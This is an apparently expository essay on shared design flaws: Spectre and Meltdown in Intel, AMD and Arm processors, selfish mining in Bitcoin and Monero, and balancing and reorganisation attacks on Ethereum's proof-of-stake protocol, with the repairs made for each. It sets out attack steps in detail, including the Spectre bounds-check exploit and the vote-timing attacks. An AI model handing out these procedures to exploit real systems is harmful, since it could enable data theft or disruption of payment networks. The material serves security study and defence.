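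## Spectre and Meltdown across competing processor makers

A processor's specification is its instruction set, which defines the commands a program may use and the results they must produce in memory and in the registers, the small stores inside the processor. Intel and AMD both use the x86 instruction set, while Arm has its own. An instruction set traditionally specifies only these visible results, not how long a command takes or what is in the caches, the small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data.

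Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) explain in *Spectre is here to stay* that many hidden internal states of a processor correspond to one visible state. The processor counts as correct if its visible states follow each other as the instruction set requires. But some hidden states make a program run faster than others, so a program with a clock can tell them apart. In January 2018 researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that read secret data this way from processors whose visible results were correct.

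### Spectre

Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. If the next step depends on that value, a fast processor uses speculative execution instead of waiting: it saves a copy of its registers, predicts which way the program will go, and carries on along that path. If the prediction is wrong, the processor restores the registers and discards the work. According to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), people had assumed that such errors had no effect on security because the processor undid them.

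The first variant of Spectre defeats a bounds check, the test that stops a program from reading past the end of a list. Kocher and colleagues use this example, in which an attacker supplies x:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256]
```

1. The attacker runs the code several times with valid values of x, so the processor learns to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker pushes array1_size and array2 out of the cache by reading a lot of other data.
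3. The attacker supplies an x so large that array1[x] falls on a secret byte elsewhere in the program's memory. Suppose the byte is 84.
4. While the processor waits for array1_size, it predicts that the check will succeed, reads the secret and requests position 84 × 256 = 21,504 of array2.
5. The value of array1_size arrives. The processor finds that x was out of bounds and discards the results, but the data from position 21,504 stays in the cache.
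6. The attacker times a read at each of the 256 possible positions. Only position 21,504 is fast, so the secret is 84.

A cache loads memory in blocks of 64 or 128 bytes, so multiplying by 256 keeps neighbouring positions in separate blocks. Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes per second this way on an Intel-based tablet. They also wrote a JavaScript version that read private memory from the Chrome process running it. The program under attack has no bug, since its bounds check is correct and it never returns the secret.

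The second variant exploits jumps whose destination the processor has to look up. The attacker trains the predictor with jumps in his own program, and the processor then speculatively sends the victim's program to instructions the attacker has chosen. These can be any instructions already in the victim's memory that leave a useful trace in the cache.

### Meltdown

Meltdown attacks the barrier between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. In 2018 operating systems usually kept the kernel's memory in every program's address space, marked off limits, because this made switching between the program and the kernel faster. A program that tried to read that memory triggered an exception, and the processor discarded the result.

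In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) found that many Intel processors passed the forbidden value to later instructions before the exception took effect. They describe this as a race between fetching the data and checking the permission. The later instructions could use the value to choose which position of an array to load into the cache, as in Spectre. The researchers read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, with an error rate of 0.02 per cent, and recovered passwords saved in Firefox. The kernel's memory usually included a map of most or all of the machine's physical memory, so other programs' data was exposed too.

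Spectre makes a program misuse memory that it has permission to read, and the attacker must find suitable code in that program. Meltdown does not depend on the victim's code, but it works only on processors that check permission too late.

### Which processors were affected

Kocher and colleagues confirmed Spectre on three generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen, and on Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips that use Arm's instruction set. By early 2019, Intel, AMD, Arm, IBM, Oracle and MIPS had reported affected products, according to Mcilroy and colleagues.

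Intel's list covered processors from its Core, Xeon, Atom, Pentium and Celeron families. Lipp and colleagues carried out Meltdown successfully on nine Intel models, from a cheap Celeron to Xeon server processors in commercial data centres, and concluded that Intel designs since at least 2010 were vulnerable.

AMD was slower to accept that both variants of Spectre affected its processors. It first called its risk from one variant "near zero", but on 11 January 2018 it said that its processors were susceptible to both, according to Fortune's *AMD Chips Vulnerable to Both Variants of Spectre Security Flaw* (2018). It said that its Radeon graphics chips, which do not use speculative execution, were not affected. Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, wrote in *An Update on AMD Processor Security for Spectre and Meltdown* that Meltdown was "not applicable" to AMD processors because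 of how they enforced privilege levels when translating memory addresses.

Arm published a table of affected cores, the processor designs it licenses to chip makers. A copy posted under Phoronix's *Spectre Variants 3a 4 Exposed As Latest Speculative Execution Vulnerabilities* lists eleven cores vulnerable to both variants of Spectre: Cortex-R7, R8, A8, A9, A12, A15, A17, A57, A72, A73 and A75. Only the A75 was also vulnerable to Meltdown. The A15, A57 and A72 had a related weakness that exposed certain system registers. According to Arm's *Cache Speculation Side-channels* (2020), this weakness is mostly harmless.

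### What diversity did and did not prevent

No instruction set required speculative execution. Arm notes that its architecture does not describe branch predictors and leaves each implementation to choose its own. It also reports that its simpler cores, which execute instructions in order, do not speculate far enough for Spectre to work. A processor could therefore conform to its instruction set and be safe. Designers introduced the weakness when they added speculation, which the instruction sets allowed without limiting what it could reveal.

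Buyers of fast processors had almost no safe choice. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) calls execution past branches the most important optimisation in "essentially every modern high-performance CPU". In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, nearly every design in that population failed on the same input. The competing companies had all adopted this technique and believed that undoing the visible results was enough, though they had not copied one another's circuits.

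Meltdown depended on a narrower design choice than Spectre, and implementation diversity protected some processors from it. Lipp and colleagues showed with a harmless test program that AMD's processors also ran instructions past a forbidden read, but the full attack failed on them. The researchers cautioned that a faster version might succeed, whereas AMD said its permission checks prevented the attack. AMD's processors escaped despite sharing an instruction set with Intel's, and the Cortex-A75 was vulnerable despite using a different one. Whether a chip had Meltdown therefore depended on internal design details that the instruction set did not specify.

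### The repairs and their cost

The main fix for Meltdown was to remove nearly all of the kernel's memory from each program's address space and give the kernel separate page tables, the records that map addresses to physical memory. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) recounts that developers had created this technique earlier to stop attackers from locating the kernel in memory. Lipp and colleagues confirmed that it blocked their attack, although x86 processors still need a few kernel locations to remain in each program's address space. The change slows every switch between program and kernel. Dave Hansen, an Intel engineer who worked on the Linux patch, put the typical slowdown at 5 per cent, and at about 30 per cent for a networking test that switched constantly.

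Spectre required several fixes because each way a processor can mispredict needs its own. Mcilroy and colleagues at Google tried them in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measured how much the fixes slowed it on the Octane benchmark.

| Repair | Variant | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A barrier instruction at every branch | 1 | 2.8 times |
| Retpoline at every indirect jump | 2 | 1.52 times |
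| Masking of array positions | 1, array bounds only | 10 per cent |
| Masking of every read after a check | 1, including checks on data types | 19 per cent |

The barrier makes the processor finish earlier work before it continues. Masking multiplies the requested position by 0 if it is out of bounds and by 1 otherwise, so even on a mispredicted path the program reads position 0 instead of the secret. A retpoline replaces an indirect jump with a sequence that the processor handles as a function return, so the processor does not consult the predictor that the attacker trained. The technique relies on how Intel's processors predict returns, and Mcilroy and colleagues warn that it does not carry over to other processor models. AMD said it was working with Linux developers on retpolines for its own chips.

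Makers can also change some of a processor's behaviour by updating its microcode, a layer of instructions inside the chip. Intel used such an update to stop two programs running on the same core from sharing predictions.

### The case against a software cure

Mcilroy and colleagues conclude that no known set of software repairs can keep secrets from untrusted code running in the same process. They had proved masking correct in a model of the first variant, but this did not help with the second, because an attacker who can send the processor to any instruction can skip the masks and barriers.

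Their hardest case is a fourth variant, in which the processor reads a memory location before an earlier write to it has finished and so gets the old value. A program therefore cannot safely assume that a read will return what it has just written. A barrier before every read would make programs slower by orders of magnitude. Protecting only one kind of temporary storage in V8 would have meant redesigning part of its compiler, with no guarantee that the protection was complete.

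Making clocks less precise does not solve the problem either, because an attacker can repeat an operation until a tiny time difference becomes large enough to measure. The researchers still leaked more than 10 bytes per second from JavaScript with a coarse clock. The repairs are also fragile. Masking doesn't change a program's visible results, so a compiler may treat it as unnecessary. A V8 engineer added an optimisation that accidentally removed some of the masks.

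Chrome's developers therefore moved each website into a separate process and relied on the hardware to keep processes apart. This supports a limited version of the claim, that software can reduce what an attacker can reach but needs the processor to enforce the boundary between processes. Later attacks have concentrated on that boundary.

### Findings since 2025

Intel processors label predictions to stop an ordinary program from influencing the kernel. In May 2025, *Branch Privilege Injection*, by Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, showed that the predictor updates its records with a delay. If the processor switches to the kernel before an update arrives, it can label the program's prediction as the kernel's. Techzine reports that Intel processors from the ninth generation onwards are vulnerable, and possibly some from the seventh. Intel issued a microcode update and said in *Branch Privilege Injection*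 (2025) that the update's effect on standard benchmarks was within normal variation. AMD and Arm processors were not affected, according to heise online's *Intel*.

Training Solo, which researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam published the same month, also attacked Intel processors. The labels separate the attacker's predictions from the kernel's, so the attacker makes the kernel run code that mistrains the kernel's own predictions.

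VMScape, an attack published by ETH Zurich in September 2025, affected all five generations of AMD's Zen processors and Intel's Coffee Lake. Neither company had fully separated the branch predictions of virtual machines from those of the host computer. A customer renting a virtual machine could therefore influence predictions for the host program that managed it, and read that program's memory. Linux developers responded by making the kernel clear the branch predictor before returning control to that program.

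AMD's *Spectre-Branch Status Eviction (BSE) Vulnerability on ARM® Processors* (2025) describes how an attacker can gain some control over the branch predictor despite existing protections. The flaw affects the Arm Cortex-A73, the A75 and early versions of the A72. AMD published the notice because it also sells chips with Arm cores. Trusted Firmware-A's *Advisory TFV-13 (CVE-2024-7881)* describes a flaw in a circuit that loads data before a program requests it. In some newer Arm cores, including the Cortex-X3 and X4, this circuit can fetch privileged data and use it as an address, much as in Meltdown.

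Apple designs its own cores for Arm's instruction set. Two attacks from 2025, SLAP and FLOP, exploited circuits in these cores that predict the address a program will read next or the value it will find there.

Most of these flaws affect only one maker's processors, because the circuits that isolate predictions differ. The makers all still need to keep one program's predictions separate from another's, but they have no common written rule for when they must do so. *CCX* (2026), a design for moving protected Intel applications to Arm hardware, uses Arm's newer defences but warns that most hardware countermeasures on both platforms have proved insufficient over time.

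### Writing down what may leak

Kocher and colleagues argued in 2018 that instruction sets had to state what a processor may reveal, because programmers could not otherwise know whether their code was safe. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, developed a framework for such statements. A contract lists what each program may leak, and a processor satisfies it if an attacker can learn nothing more. Formally, for every program p and every pair of starting states s and t:

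if C(p, s) = C(p, t), then H(p, s) = H(p, t)

C is the list of leaks the contract permits, and H is everything an attacker can observe on the hardware, such as which data is in the cache. If the contract permits no difference between two runs, the attacker must not observe any difference between them.

Suppose a contract permits a program to leak only the addresses it reads when executed in order, and s and t differ only in the secret byte, which is 84 in s and 85 in t. When x is out of bounds, in-order execution never reads array2, so s and t produce the same list of addresses. But a processor vulnerable to Spectre speculatively loads position 21,504 of array2 for s and position 21,760 for t, so it breaks the contract.

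A weaker contract could also permit leaks from mispredicted paths. The lists would then differ, so the same processor would conform and the programmer would have to add a barrier or a mask. The contract therefore determines who must fix the leak. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) shows how engineers can check a chip's design against a contract of the first kind before they manufacture the chip.

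A contract can be wrong, and every maker who adopts it will then share the error. If C and H cover only the cache, a processor can pass the check and still leak information through how long its multiplication unit is busy, a route that Kocher and colleagues suggested but did not test. Attackers also keep finding new sources of leaks. In *Fallout* (2019), Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues used the store buffer, which nobody had attacked this way before, to recover data that the kernel had just written. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) acknowledges that researchers do not precisely understand speculation in current processors, and proposes models that they can extend whenever someone discovers another mechanism.

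The objection is sound, but it applies even more strongly to the unwritten assumption, which contracts would replace. Nobody could test a processor against that assumption, so the same mistake lasted for decades at every company. Researchers can check a written contract for errors by comparing it with real chips. *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (2026) aims to derive contracts for processors whose internal design is secret, which would help with that comparison.

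Makers have so far put only parts of such a promise in writing. Intel's engineers told Kocher and colleagues that they would redefine an existing barrier instruction to guarantee that it blocks speculation. Arm added fields that show whether a processor has hardware protection against the second variant of Spectre and against Meltdown. It also introduced a barrier, CSDB, which together with a masking instruction protects against the first variant on all its present and future processors. Arm later changed the definition of CSDB significantly, but said that programs written for the old definition were still protected.

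## Selfish mining in Bitcoin's consensus design

The cryptocurrency Bitcoin depends on the assumption that the people who maintain its ledger earn the most by following its rules. In 2013, two researchers showed that this assumption can be false even when every program works correctly.

### Blocks, work and forks

Bitcoin has no bank or central server. Its ledger, the blockchain, is a sequence of blocks, each containing a batch of payments and the previous block's ID. Miners compete to add the next block through proof of work. A miner runs the block's contents through a hash function, changing a number each time, until the result falls below a target. Nobody knows a shortcut, so a miner with a tenth of the network's computing power finds about a tenth of the blocks. The finder receives new bitcoins and the payments' fees. A small miner could wait years to find a block, so miners typically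 join pools, which combine their members' power and divide the rewards.

Sometimes two miners extend the same block at almost the same time, and the chain forks into two branches. Under Bitcoin's fork-choice rule, each computer follows the branch that took the most work to produce, normally the longest, and in a tie keeps the one it received first. Once somebody extends one branch, everyone moves to it. The blocks on the other branch become orphans, and their miners earn nothing for them.

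Under Bitcoin's rules, miners should publish a block as soon as they find it. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2020), in *Profit lag and alternate network mining*, observe that Bitcoin's pseudonymous designer, Satoshi Nakamoto, implicitly treated this as also the most profitable strategy. A miner who delays risks losing the reward to a faster rival.

### How selfish mining works

In *Majority is not Enough* (2013), Eyal and Sirer described a strategy in which a pool accepts this risk to waste other miners' work. The pool hides each block it finds and keeps extending its private branch, while honest miners (those who follow the rules) work on a public branch they will probably have to abandon. The pool's lead is the number of blocks by which its branch is ahead.

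| Pool's lead | If the pool finds the next block | If honest miners find the next block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | It hides the block. The lead becomes 1. | It accepts their block. The lead stays 0. |
| 1 | It hides this block too. The lead becomes 2. | It publishes its block at once, creating a tie. |
| Tie | It publishes and earns both blocks. | They earn both blocks if they built on their own, or one each with the pool if they built on the pool's. |
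| 2 | It hides the block. The lead becomes 3. | It publishes its whole branch and wins. The lead returns to 0. |
| 3 or more | It hides the block. The lead grows by 1. | It publishes one block. The lead shrinks by 1. |

The pool can lose a hidden block only when its lead is 1, so much depends on what happens in a tie. Let α be the pool's share of all computing power, and γ the share of honest miners, by power, who build on the pool's block in a tie. Eyal and Sirer calculated how often the system is in each state and what each side earns there. The pool's share of the blocks in the final chain is

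R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

For α = 0.4 and γ = 0, this gives 0.1664 / 0.344, or about 48.4 per cent of the rewards for 40 per cent of the power. Out of every 1,000 blocks found, the pool finds 400 and honest miners find 600. About 341 of the pool's blocks and 364 of the honest miners' reach the final chain, so the pool wastes 15 per cent of its work and honest miners waste 39 per cent.

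Selfish mining beats honest mining when α is greater than

(1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ)

The threshold is 1/3 if no honest miners build on the pool's block, 1/4 if half of them do, and zero if they all do. Eyal and Sirer thought a pool could bring this fraction, γ, close to 1 by flooding the network with fake nodes that spread its blocks and ignore its rivals' blocks.

They also predicted that a pool above the threshold would keep growing, because its members earn more as it gets larger. Once it had a majority, it could take all the rewards and block any payment. This prediction assumes that miners readily switch pools for extra income and stay loyal to their pool. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco note that members could also mine selfishly against their own pool.

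### Why another program does not help

If five teams independently wrote Bitcoin software without making a mistake, all five programs would still accept the selfish pool's blocks, which contain valid payments and genuine proof of work. They would also switch to the pool's branch whenever it had more work than their own. None could determine whether a block arrived late because someone hid it or because the network was slow.

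The mistaken claim is that following the rules is each miner's best strategy when everyone else follows them. *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) says that fair decentralised consensus requires this condition to be a robust outcome, and notes that the condition fails for a miner with more than a quarter of the mining power when γ is 1/2. Eyal and Sirer wrote that the protocol "as prescribed and implemented" did not meet the condition.

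A team could make its program refuse suspicious blocks, but its users might then follow a different chain from everyone else. In March 2013 a bug split Bitcoin's chain, and the two largest pools had to abandon one branch by hand. Bitcoin programs can therefore differ little in which chain they accept, except in how they break ties.

### Better strategies for the attacker

Eyal and Sirer's strategy is not the best available. After each new block, a selfish mining pool can give up its private branch, publish enough of it to overtake the public one, publish enough to tie, or wait. In *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015) gave an algorithm for choosing among these options so that the pool's long-run share of the chain is as high as possible, to within a small error.

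A pool following the optimal policy sometimes keeps mining on its hidden branch when it is behind. With about a third of the power and γ = 0, a pool with one hidden block against two public ones should continue, and give up only when the public branch reaches three. The pool also forces ties more often. The gains over Eyal and Sirer's strategy are modest. With exactly a third of the power, where their strategy only breaks even, the optimal policy earns 33.7 per cent of the rewards. With 47.5 per cent of the power, it earns 80.2 per cent of the rewards, compared with 78.3 per cent for theirs.

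These figures assume that blocks reach everyone instantly. When Sapirshtein and colleagues allowed for delays, the threshold disappeared, and a miner of any size could gain by occasionally breaking the rules. Their proof relies on occasions when delays have left a miner with a long branch just one block behind the public one. The miner would lose so many blocks by giving up that trying to catch up is worthwhile, even with a small chance of success. For a small miner such occasions must be extremely rare, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

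### The attack pays only after the difficulty falls

Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle every 2,016 blocks so that a block appears about every ten minutes. The formula counts only blocks in the chain. When selfish mining creates orphans, the chain grows more slowly, and the next adjustment makes the puzzle easier, just as it would if miners had left.

Until the difficulty adjusts, the selfish pool loses money too. In the example with 40 per cent of the power, it gets 341 blocks into the chain in the time honest mining would have earned it 400. The first 2,016 blocks take almost 20 days instead of 14. The difficulty then falls, and the pool starts to recover its losses. By Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formula, it breaks even about 34 days after it began. In their own example, a pool with 10 per cent of the power and γ = 0.9 takes ten weeks to break even.

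They had proved earlier that honest mining is the most profitable strategy if the difficulty never changes. *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* (2021) likewise traces the extra revenue to the difficulty adjustment. Some researchers suggested alternating between selfish and honest mining to profit sooner from the lower difficulty. But the difficulty rises again after each honest period, and in the ten per cent example a pool using this strategy needs more than six months to get permanently ahead.

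A miner can even exploit the difficulty adjustment without hiding a block. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco consider a miner who obeys the rules of both networks but leaves Bitcoin for a currency with the same puzzle and returns once Bitcoin's difficulty has fallen. With 10 per cent of the mining power, this miner earns about 5 per cent more than by staying, if both currencies pay equally well and nobody else reacts.

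### Has anyone done it?

The usual objection is that selfish mining has hardly been seen in Bitcoin. In 2020, Grunspan and Pérez-Marco attributed this to the initial loss, since few miners would accept weeks of lower income on the assumption that conditions would stay the same. The risk of discovery is another deterrent, because a pool can hide its identity but not the orphaned blocks it causes. In the model in *Bitcoin Blockchain Dynamics* (2015), selfish mining raises the number of orphaned blocks from 0.5 to 10.8 a day.

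Displaced blocks quickly raise suspicion of selfish mining. Adrian (2026) reports in *Block 941.880* that on 23 March 2026 the pool Foundry USA displaced two blocks found by AntPool and ViaBTC. A researcher cited in U.Today's *Bitcoin Researcher Explains Why Block Reorg Was Not Malicious Attack* attributed this to ordinary network delay. The best evidence is that Foundry briefly worked on its rivals' blocks, which a pool with a hidden branch would have no reason to do. The researcher also noted that the two blocks brought Foundry only 0.025 bitcoin in fees, but this is weaker evidence because most of a block's reward is newly created coins.

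The clearest test came from Monero, another proof-of-work cryptocurrency. In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project that directs its miners' computers to outside tasks, announced a "51% takeover" of Monero and called it a demonstration of selfish mining. Monero hides who receives each reward, so Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified Qubic's blocks from patterns in the data, records of Qubic's network traffic, and keys that Qubic later released. Of the 13,000 blocks they first attributed to Qubic by pattern, 12,989 also appeared in a separate list kept by Monero users.

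Qubic produced 23.38 per cent of blocks on average. It approached or briefly passed half in a few individual hours, but never reached 51 per cent over a day or a week. In ten periods of suspected selfish mining, it averaged 28.33 per cent of the mining power, and γ was close to zero because its blocks tended to reach other computers after its rivals' blocks. For these values the formula gives 24.6 per cent of the chain, and Qubic got 25.75 per cent, both below its share of the power.

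The individual periods also roughly fit the theory. In five of them Qubic had less than a third of the mining power, the threshold for γ = 0, and each time its share of the chain was smaller than its share of the power. In the five periods above a third, it came out ahead in two, level in one and behind in two. Some of these periods were short, and Qubic kept changing its strategy. In its worst period it also wasted work by repeatedly mining two blocks on the same predecessor, probably because of a coordination failure.

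Monero updates its difficulty continuously from recent blocks, so a selfish miner benefits sooner than on Bitcoin. Lee and Kim estimate that this gave Qubic about 462 extra blocks in the gaps after the ten periods. Qubic still ended with 11,045 blocks, 4.0 per cent fewer than the 11,505 expected from honest mining.

Qubic may have had other motives. It sold the Monero it mined to buy back its own token and pay its miners bonuses, and it gained publicity. The token nevertheless lost 43 per cent of its value between 1 August and 17 October, while Monero lost 1 per cent. Bitcoinist's *Qubic Launches Dogecoin Mining Phase 3* (April 2026) reported that Qubic had announced leaving Monero to mine Dogecoin.

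Qubic also harmed Monero's users. In September 2025 it replaced 18 blocks that the network had already accepted, and observers counted 118 voided transactions, according to Protos' *Qubic voids over 100 Monero transactions with longest ever ‘reorg’*. Selfish mining is hard to profit from, as the sceptics argued, but a profit threshold does not deter a miner willing to lose block rewards.

### Repairs and their limits

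Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between tied branches. This rule sets γ at 1/2 and the threshold at 1/4, and each miner can adopt it without waiting for the others. But some pools already had more than a quarter of Bitcoin's mining power in 2013. Sapirshtein and colleagues found that the true threshold under this rule is lower, at 23.2 per cent, because a pool that catches up late can still force an even tie.

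Choosing randomly between tied blocks also helps a badly connected pool. Honest miners almost never built on Qubic's block in a tie, but under this rule half of them would have. With 28.33 per cent of the mining power and γ = 1/2, the formula gives Qubic 30.0 per cent of the chain, so it would have gained rather than lost once the difficulty had adjusted.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proposed in *On profitability of selfish mining* (2018) that the difficulty formula should count orphans, so that difficulty would no longer fall because work was wasted on them. Ethereum had made a similar change in 2017. Every Bitcoin program would have to adopt the new formula together, because the difficulty determines which blocks are valid. The change would do little against an attacker like Qubic, which carried on at a loss, or against miners who switch between currencies.

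After the campaign, Monero's developers discussed rules that give less weight to blocks published late. Lee and Kim caution that these rules depend on assumptions about how fast blocks travel, since an honest miner with a slow connection can look like a selfish one. Developers also discussed "detective mining", in which other pools find out which hidden block a selfish pool is extending and build on it. Monero users had already tried something similar by reconstructing Qubic's hidden blocks from its network traffic and publishing them early. Qubic encrypted the traffic and later stopped including the transactions in it, so that nobody could rebuild a block in time.

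Other designs change what earns a reward. Fruitchain pays miners for solving smaller puzzles, and if a rival orphans the block containing a solution, a later block can still include it. *Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios* (2026) compares Fruitchain with Bitcoin's design and another alternative, Strongchain, in simulations with one or more selfish pools. Bitcoin could not adopt such a design without replacing much of its consensus protocol. Ethereum replaced its consensus protocol in September 2022, when it gave up proof of work, but researchers found attacks on its new fork-choice rule too.

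## Attacks on Ethereum's consensus protocol and the proposer boost

Ethereum replaced proof of work with proof of stake, in which people deposit its currency, ether, for the right to help maintain the ledger. Each deposit entitles a computer, called a validator, to vote on which blocks belong in the chain. Signing a block takes almost no computation, so the protocol relies on penalties. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks or votes, others can submit the pair as proof and the validator loses part of its deposit, a penalty called slashing.

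The new consensus protocol, Gasper, started in December 2020 on a separate chain, the beacon chain, which did not process payments until September 2022. Researchers found most of the known attacks before payments depended on the protocol.

### How Gasper works

Gasper divides time into 12-second slots and groups 32 slots into an epoch. For each slot, it picks one validator at random to propose a block and a committee of others, the attesters, to vote. Every validator votes once per epoch. Attesters vote when the slot's block arrives, or four seconds into the slot if it has not arrived by then.

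*Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) introduced Gasper, which joins two mechanisms. One is a fork-choice rule called LMD GHOST. At each fork, a validator's software adds up the votes for each branch, including votes for later blocks on it, and follows the branch with the larger total. It counts only the latest vote from each validator. It repeats this process until it reaches a block with no successor. Suppose block B has 30 votes, while its rival C has 25 and C's successor D has another 10. The software chooses C's branch by 35 votes to 30 and ends at D.

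The other mechanism, Casper FFG, makes blocks final. Each vote also names a checkpoint, usually the first block of an epoch. A checkpoint becomes justified when validators with two-thirds of the stake vote for it, and another round of voting makes it final. This normally takes about two epochs, or 13 minutes. The fork-choice rule excludes branches that conflict with a final block.

Several teams have written consensus clients for validators, including Prysm, Lighthouse, Teku and Lodestar. These clients all implement Gasper, so they share any flaw in it. As with Bitcoin's rules, no team can safely fix such a flaw alone.

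### The balancing attack

Shortly before the beacon chain launched, *Ebb-and-Flow Protocols* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2020) showed how a small group of validators could stop Gasper from finalizing any block.

1. The attacker waits until one of his validators is the proposer in the first slot of an epoch. It signs two conflicting blocks, Left and Right, and shows each to half of the committee. Each half votes for the block it has seen, which produces a tie.
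2. The attacker has held back some votes of his own. Before the next committee votes, he sends a vote for Left to half of its members and a vote for Right to the other half. Each half sees its own branch in front and votes for it.
3. The delayed votes then reach everyone and the tie returns. The attacker repeats the process in the following slots.

Neither branch gets two-thirds of the votes, so nothing becomes final. The attacker needs about six validators in each slot of the first epoch, a tiny share if the committees are large. An attacker with 1 per cent of the stake would wait an average of 100 epochs, or less than 11 hours, for a suitable first slot.

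The attack assumes that every message arrives within a known time limit and that the attacker can choose each message's delay up to that limit. Gasper's designers had claimed that it would keep finalising blocks only if delays were random. Neu and colleagues argued that a government or a malicious network provider could control some delays. Ethereum's developers considered such fine control unrealistic and launched without a fix, according to *Part 3* of eth2book, Benjamin Edgington's annotated edition of the rules.

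A year later, Schwarz-Schilling, Neu and colleagues removed that assumption in *Three Attacks on Proof-of-Stake Ethereum* (2021). Their attacker must control the proposers of the first two slots of an epoch. Each proposer signs only one block, and the attacker releases both blocks late to create a tie between two chains, Left and Right. If validators break ties in favour of Left, the attacker sends everyone a single vote for Right just before the voting deadline, timed so that about half of the committee receives it before voting. That half votes for Right, and the rest vote for Left. The attacker then uses his own votes to correct any imbalance.

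To check whether such timing was possible, the researchers built a copy of Ethereum's messaging network from 750 rented computers in 15 regions. Messages from one sender took about 100 milliseconds to reach half of the network, with little variation. In simulations using the measured delays, an attacker with 15 per cent of the stake could stop finality for dozens of slots even if his timing was off by 10 milliseconds. He could also adjust the timing and try again, because the protocol had no penalty for any of his actions.

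Larger committees make this version easier. If 10,000 honest attesters each chose a branch by tossing a coin, the two totals would typically differ by about 100 votes, so the attacker would need votes equal to only about 1 per cent of the committee to restore the tie.

### Removing an honest block with one vote

In a reorganisation, validators switch to another branch and abandon blocks they had treated as part of the chain. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues showed that, under the original rule, a proposer could remove the next honest block with one extra vote.

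1. In slot 1, the attacker builds block A on the current head of the chain but keeps it private. One of his attesters privately votes for it. Honest attesters see no new block and vote for the old head.
2. In slot 2, an honest proposer publishes block B, also built on the old head. The attacker immediately releases A and the vote for it.
3. B has no votes yet, because votes count only from the next slot. The honest votes from slot 1 support the common predecessor of A and B, so they favour neither. A leads by one vote to none, and honest attesters vote for it.
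4. In slot 3, the next proposer builds on A, and B drops out of the chain.

A and its vote must reach most of the attesters before B does, because attesters may vote as soon as B arrives. The researchers considered this difficult but practical for an attacker with computers in many parts of the network. The attacker would also need to control both the proposer and at least one attester in slot 1. An attacker with 200 of the 230,000 validators active in October 2021, or 0.09 per cent of the stake, had a better than 99.6 per cent chance of getting such a slot on any given day.

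By publishing late, the attacker gains about 12 more seconds to collect transactions, which he can choose and order to earn more. *Low-cost attacks on Ethereum 2.0 by sub-1/3 stakeholders* (2021) described an earlier attack that needed a large share of the validators because it had to outvote the honest attesters who had already supported B. The Ethereum Foundation cited that attack when it proposed a change to the fork-choice rule.

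An attacker who uses only private votes to remove several blocks in a row must still match whole honest committees. He can avoid this by using the balancing attack to divide those committees. If he controls message delays, he needs only 19 validators to remove ten blocks.

### The proposer boost

In November 2021, Ethereum's developers added the proposer boost to the specification. When a block arrives in the first four seconds of its slot, validators add extra weight to its branch until the slot ends. In a balancing attack, this lets an honest proposer break the tie if the extra weight exceeds that of the votes the attacker has withheld.

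Suppose each committee has a weight of 100 and the boost is 40. In the short reorganisation attack, B has a weight of 40 when the slot 2 attesters vote, so A needs more than 40 private votes instead of one. If the attacker proposes only in slot 1, he can use only that slot's committee, so he needs more than 40 per cent of it. If he also proposes in the previous slot, he can save votes from two committees and needs just over 20 per cent of each.

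Malicious proposers receive the boost too. The specification at one point set it at 70 per cent of a committee's weight, which Francesco and Caspar, in *Proposer Boost considerations*, argued was too high. An attacker with 10 per cent of the stake who proposed the blocks immediately before and after an honest block could use 20 votes of his own and a boost of 70. Together these match the 90 honest votes for the block in the middle. With a boost of 40, the same attack requires 20 per cent of the stake:

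20 + 20 + 40 = 80

A boost of 40 per cent therefore protects equally against an attacker who saves votes from two slots in a row and against one who surrounds an honest block. Francesco and Caspar thought any value from 40 to 43 per cent was reasonable and slightly preferred 40. The January 2026 edition of eth2book gives the value as 40, although the specification it annotates is from 2023.

Client teams released the boost at different times in April and May 2022. On 25 May, when about half of the network's computers were using it, the beacon chain underwent a seven-block reorganisation. The uneven release of the repair caused the reorganisation because clients were temporarily following different fork-choice rules. This kind of diversity made the network less reliable. The teams have coordinated later changes more closely.

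### Double votes and the next repair

By then, *Two Attacks On Proof-of-Stake GHOST/Ethereum* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2022) had described a balancing attack that worked despite the boost. The attack exploited the rule that if a validator voted for two blocks in the same slot, other validators counted whichever vote they received first and ignored the second.

In their example, each committee has 100 validators, the boost is worth 70 votes, and the attacker controls 20 per cent of each committee. The attacker also controls five proposers in a row and secretly builds two branches, Left and Right. In each of the first four slots, his 20 attesters vote for both branches, giving each branch 80 votes. He then releases the branches so that half of the honest validators receive Left's votes first and the other half receive Right's first. In slot 6, an honest proposer extends Left, so Left gets the boost.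 The table gives Left's weight followed by Right's.

| Validators that received first | Before slot 6 | While Left has the boost | After slot 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left's votes | 80 to 0 | 150 to 0 | 120 to 40 |
| Right's votes | 0 to 80 | 70 to 80 | 40 to 120 |

Even with the boost, half of the honest validators still see Right in front. Each half adds 40 votes to its own branch, so the split continues in the next slot. Both halves soon receive all the votes, but the rule prevents them from correcting their counts. An attacker with 20 per cent of the stake has a 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, chance of controlling any given run of five slots. With 7,200 slots a day, this would happen about twice a day.

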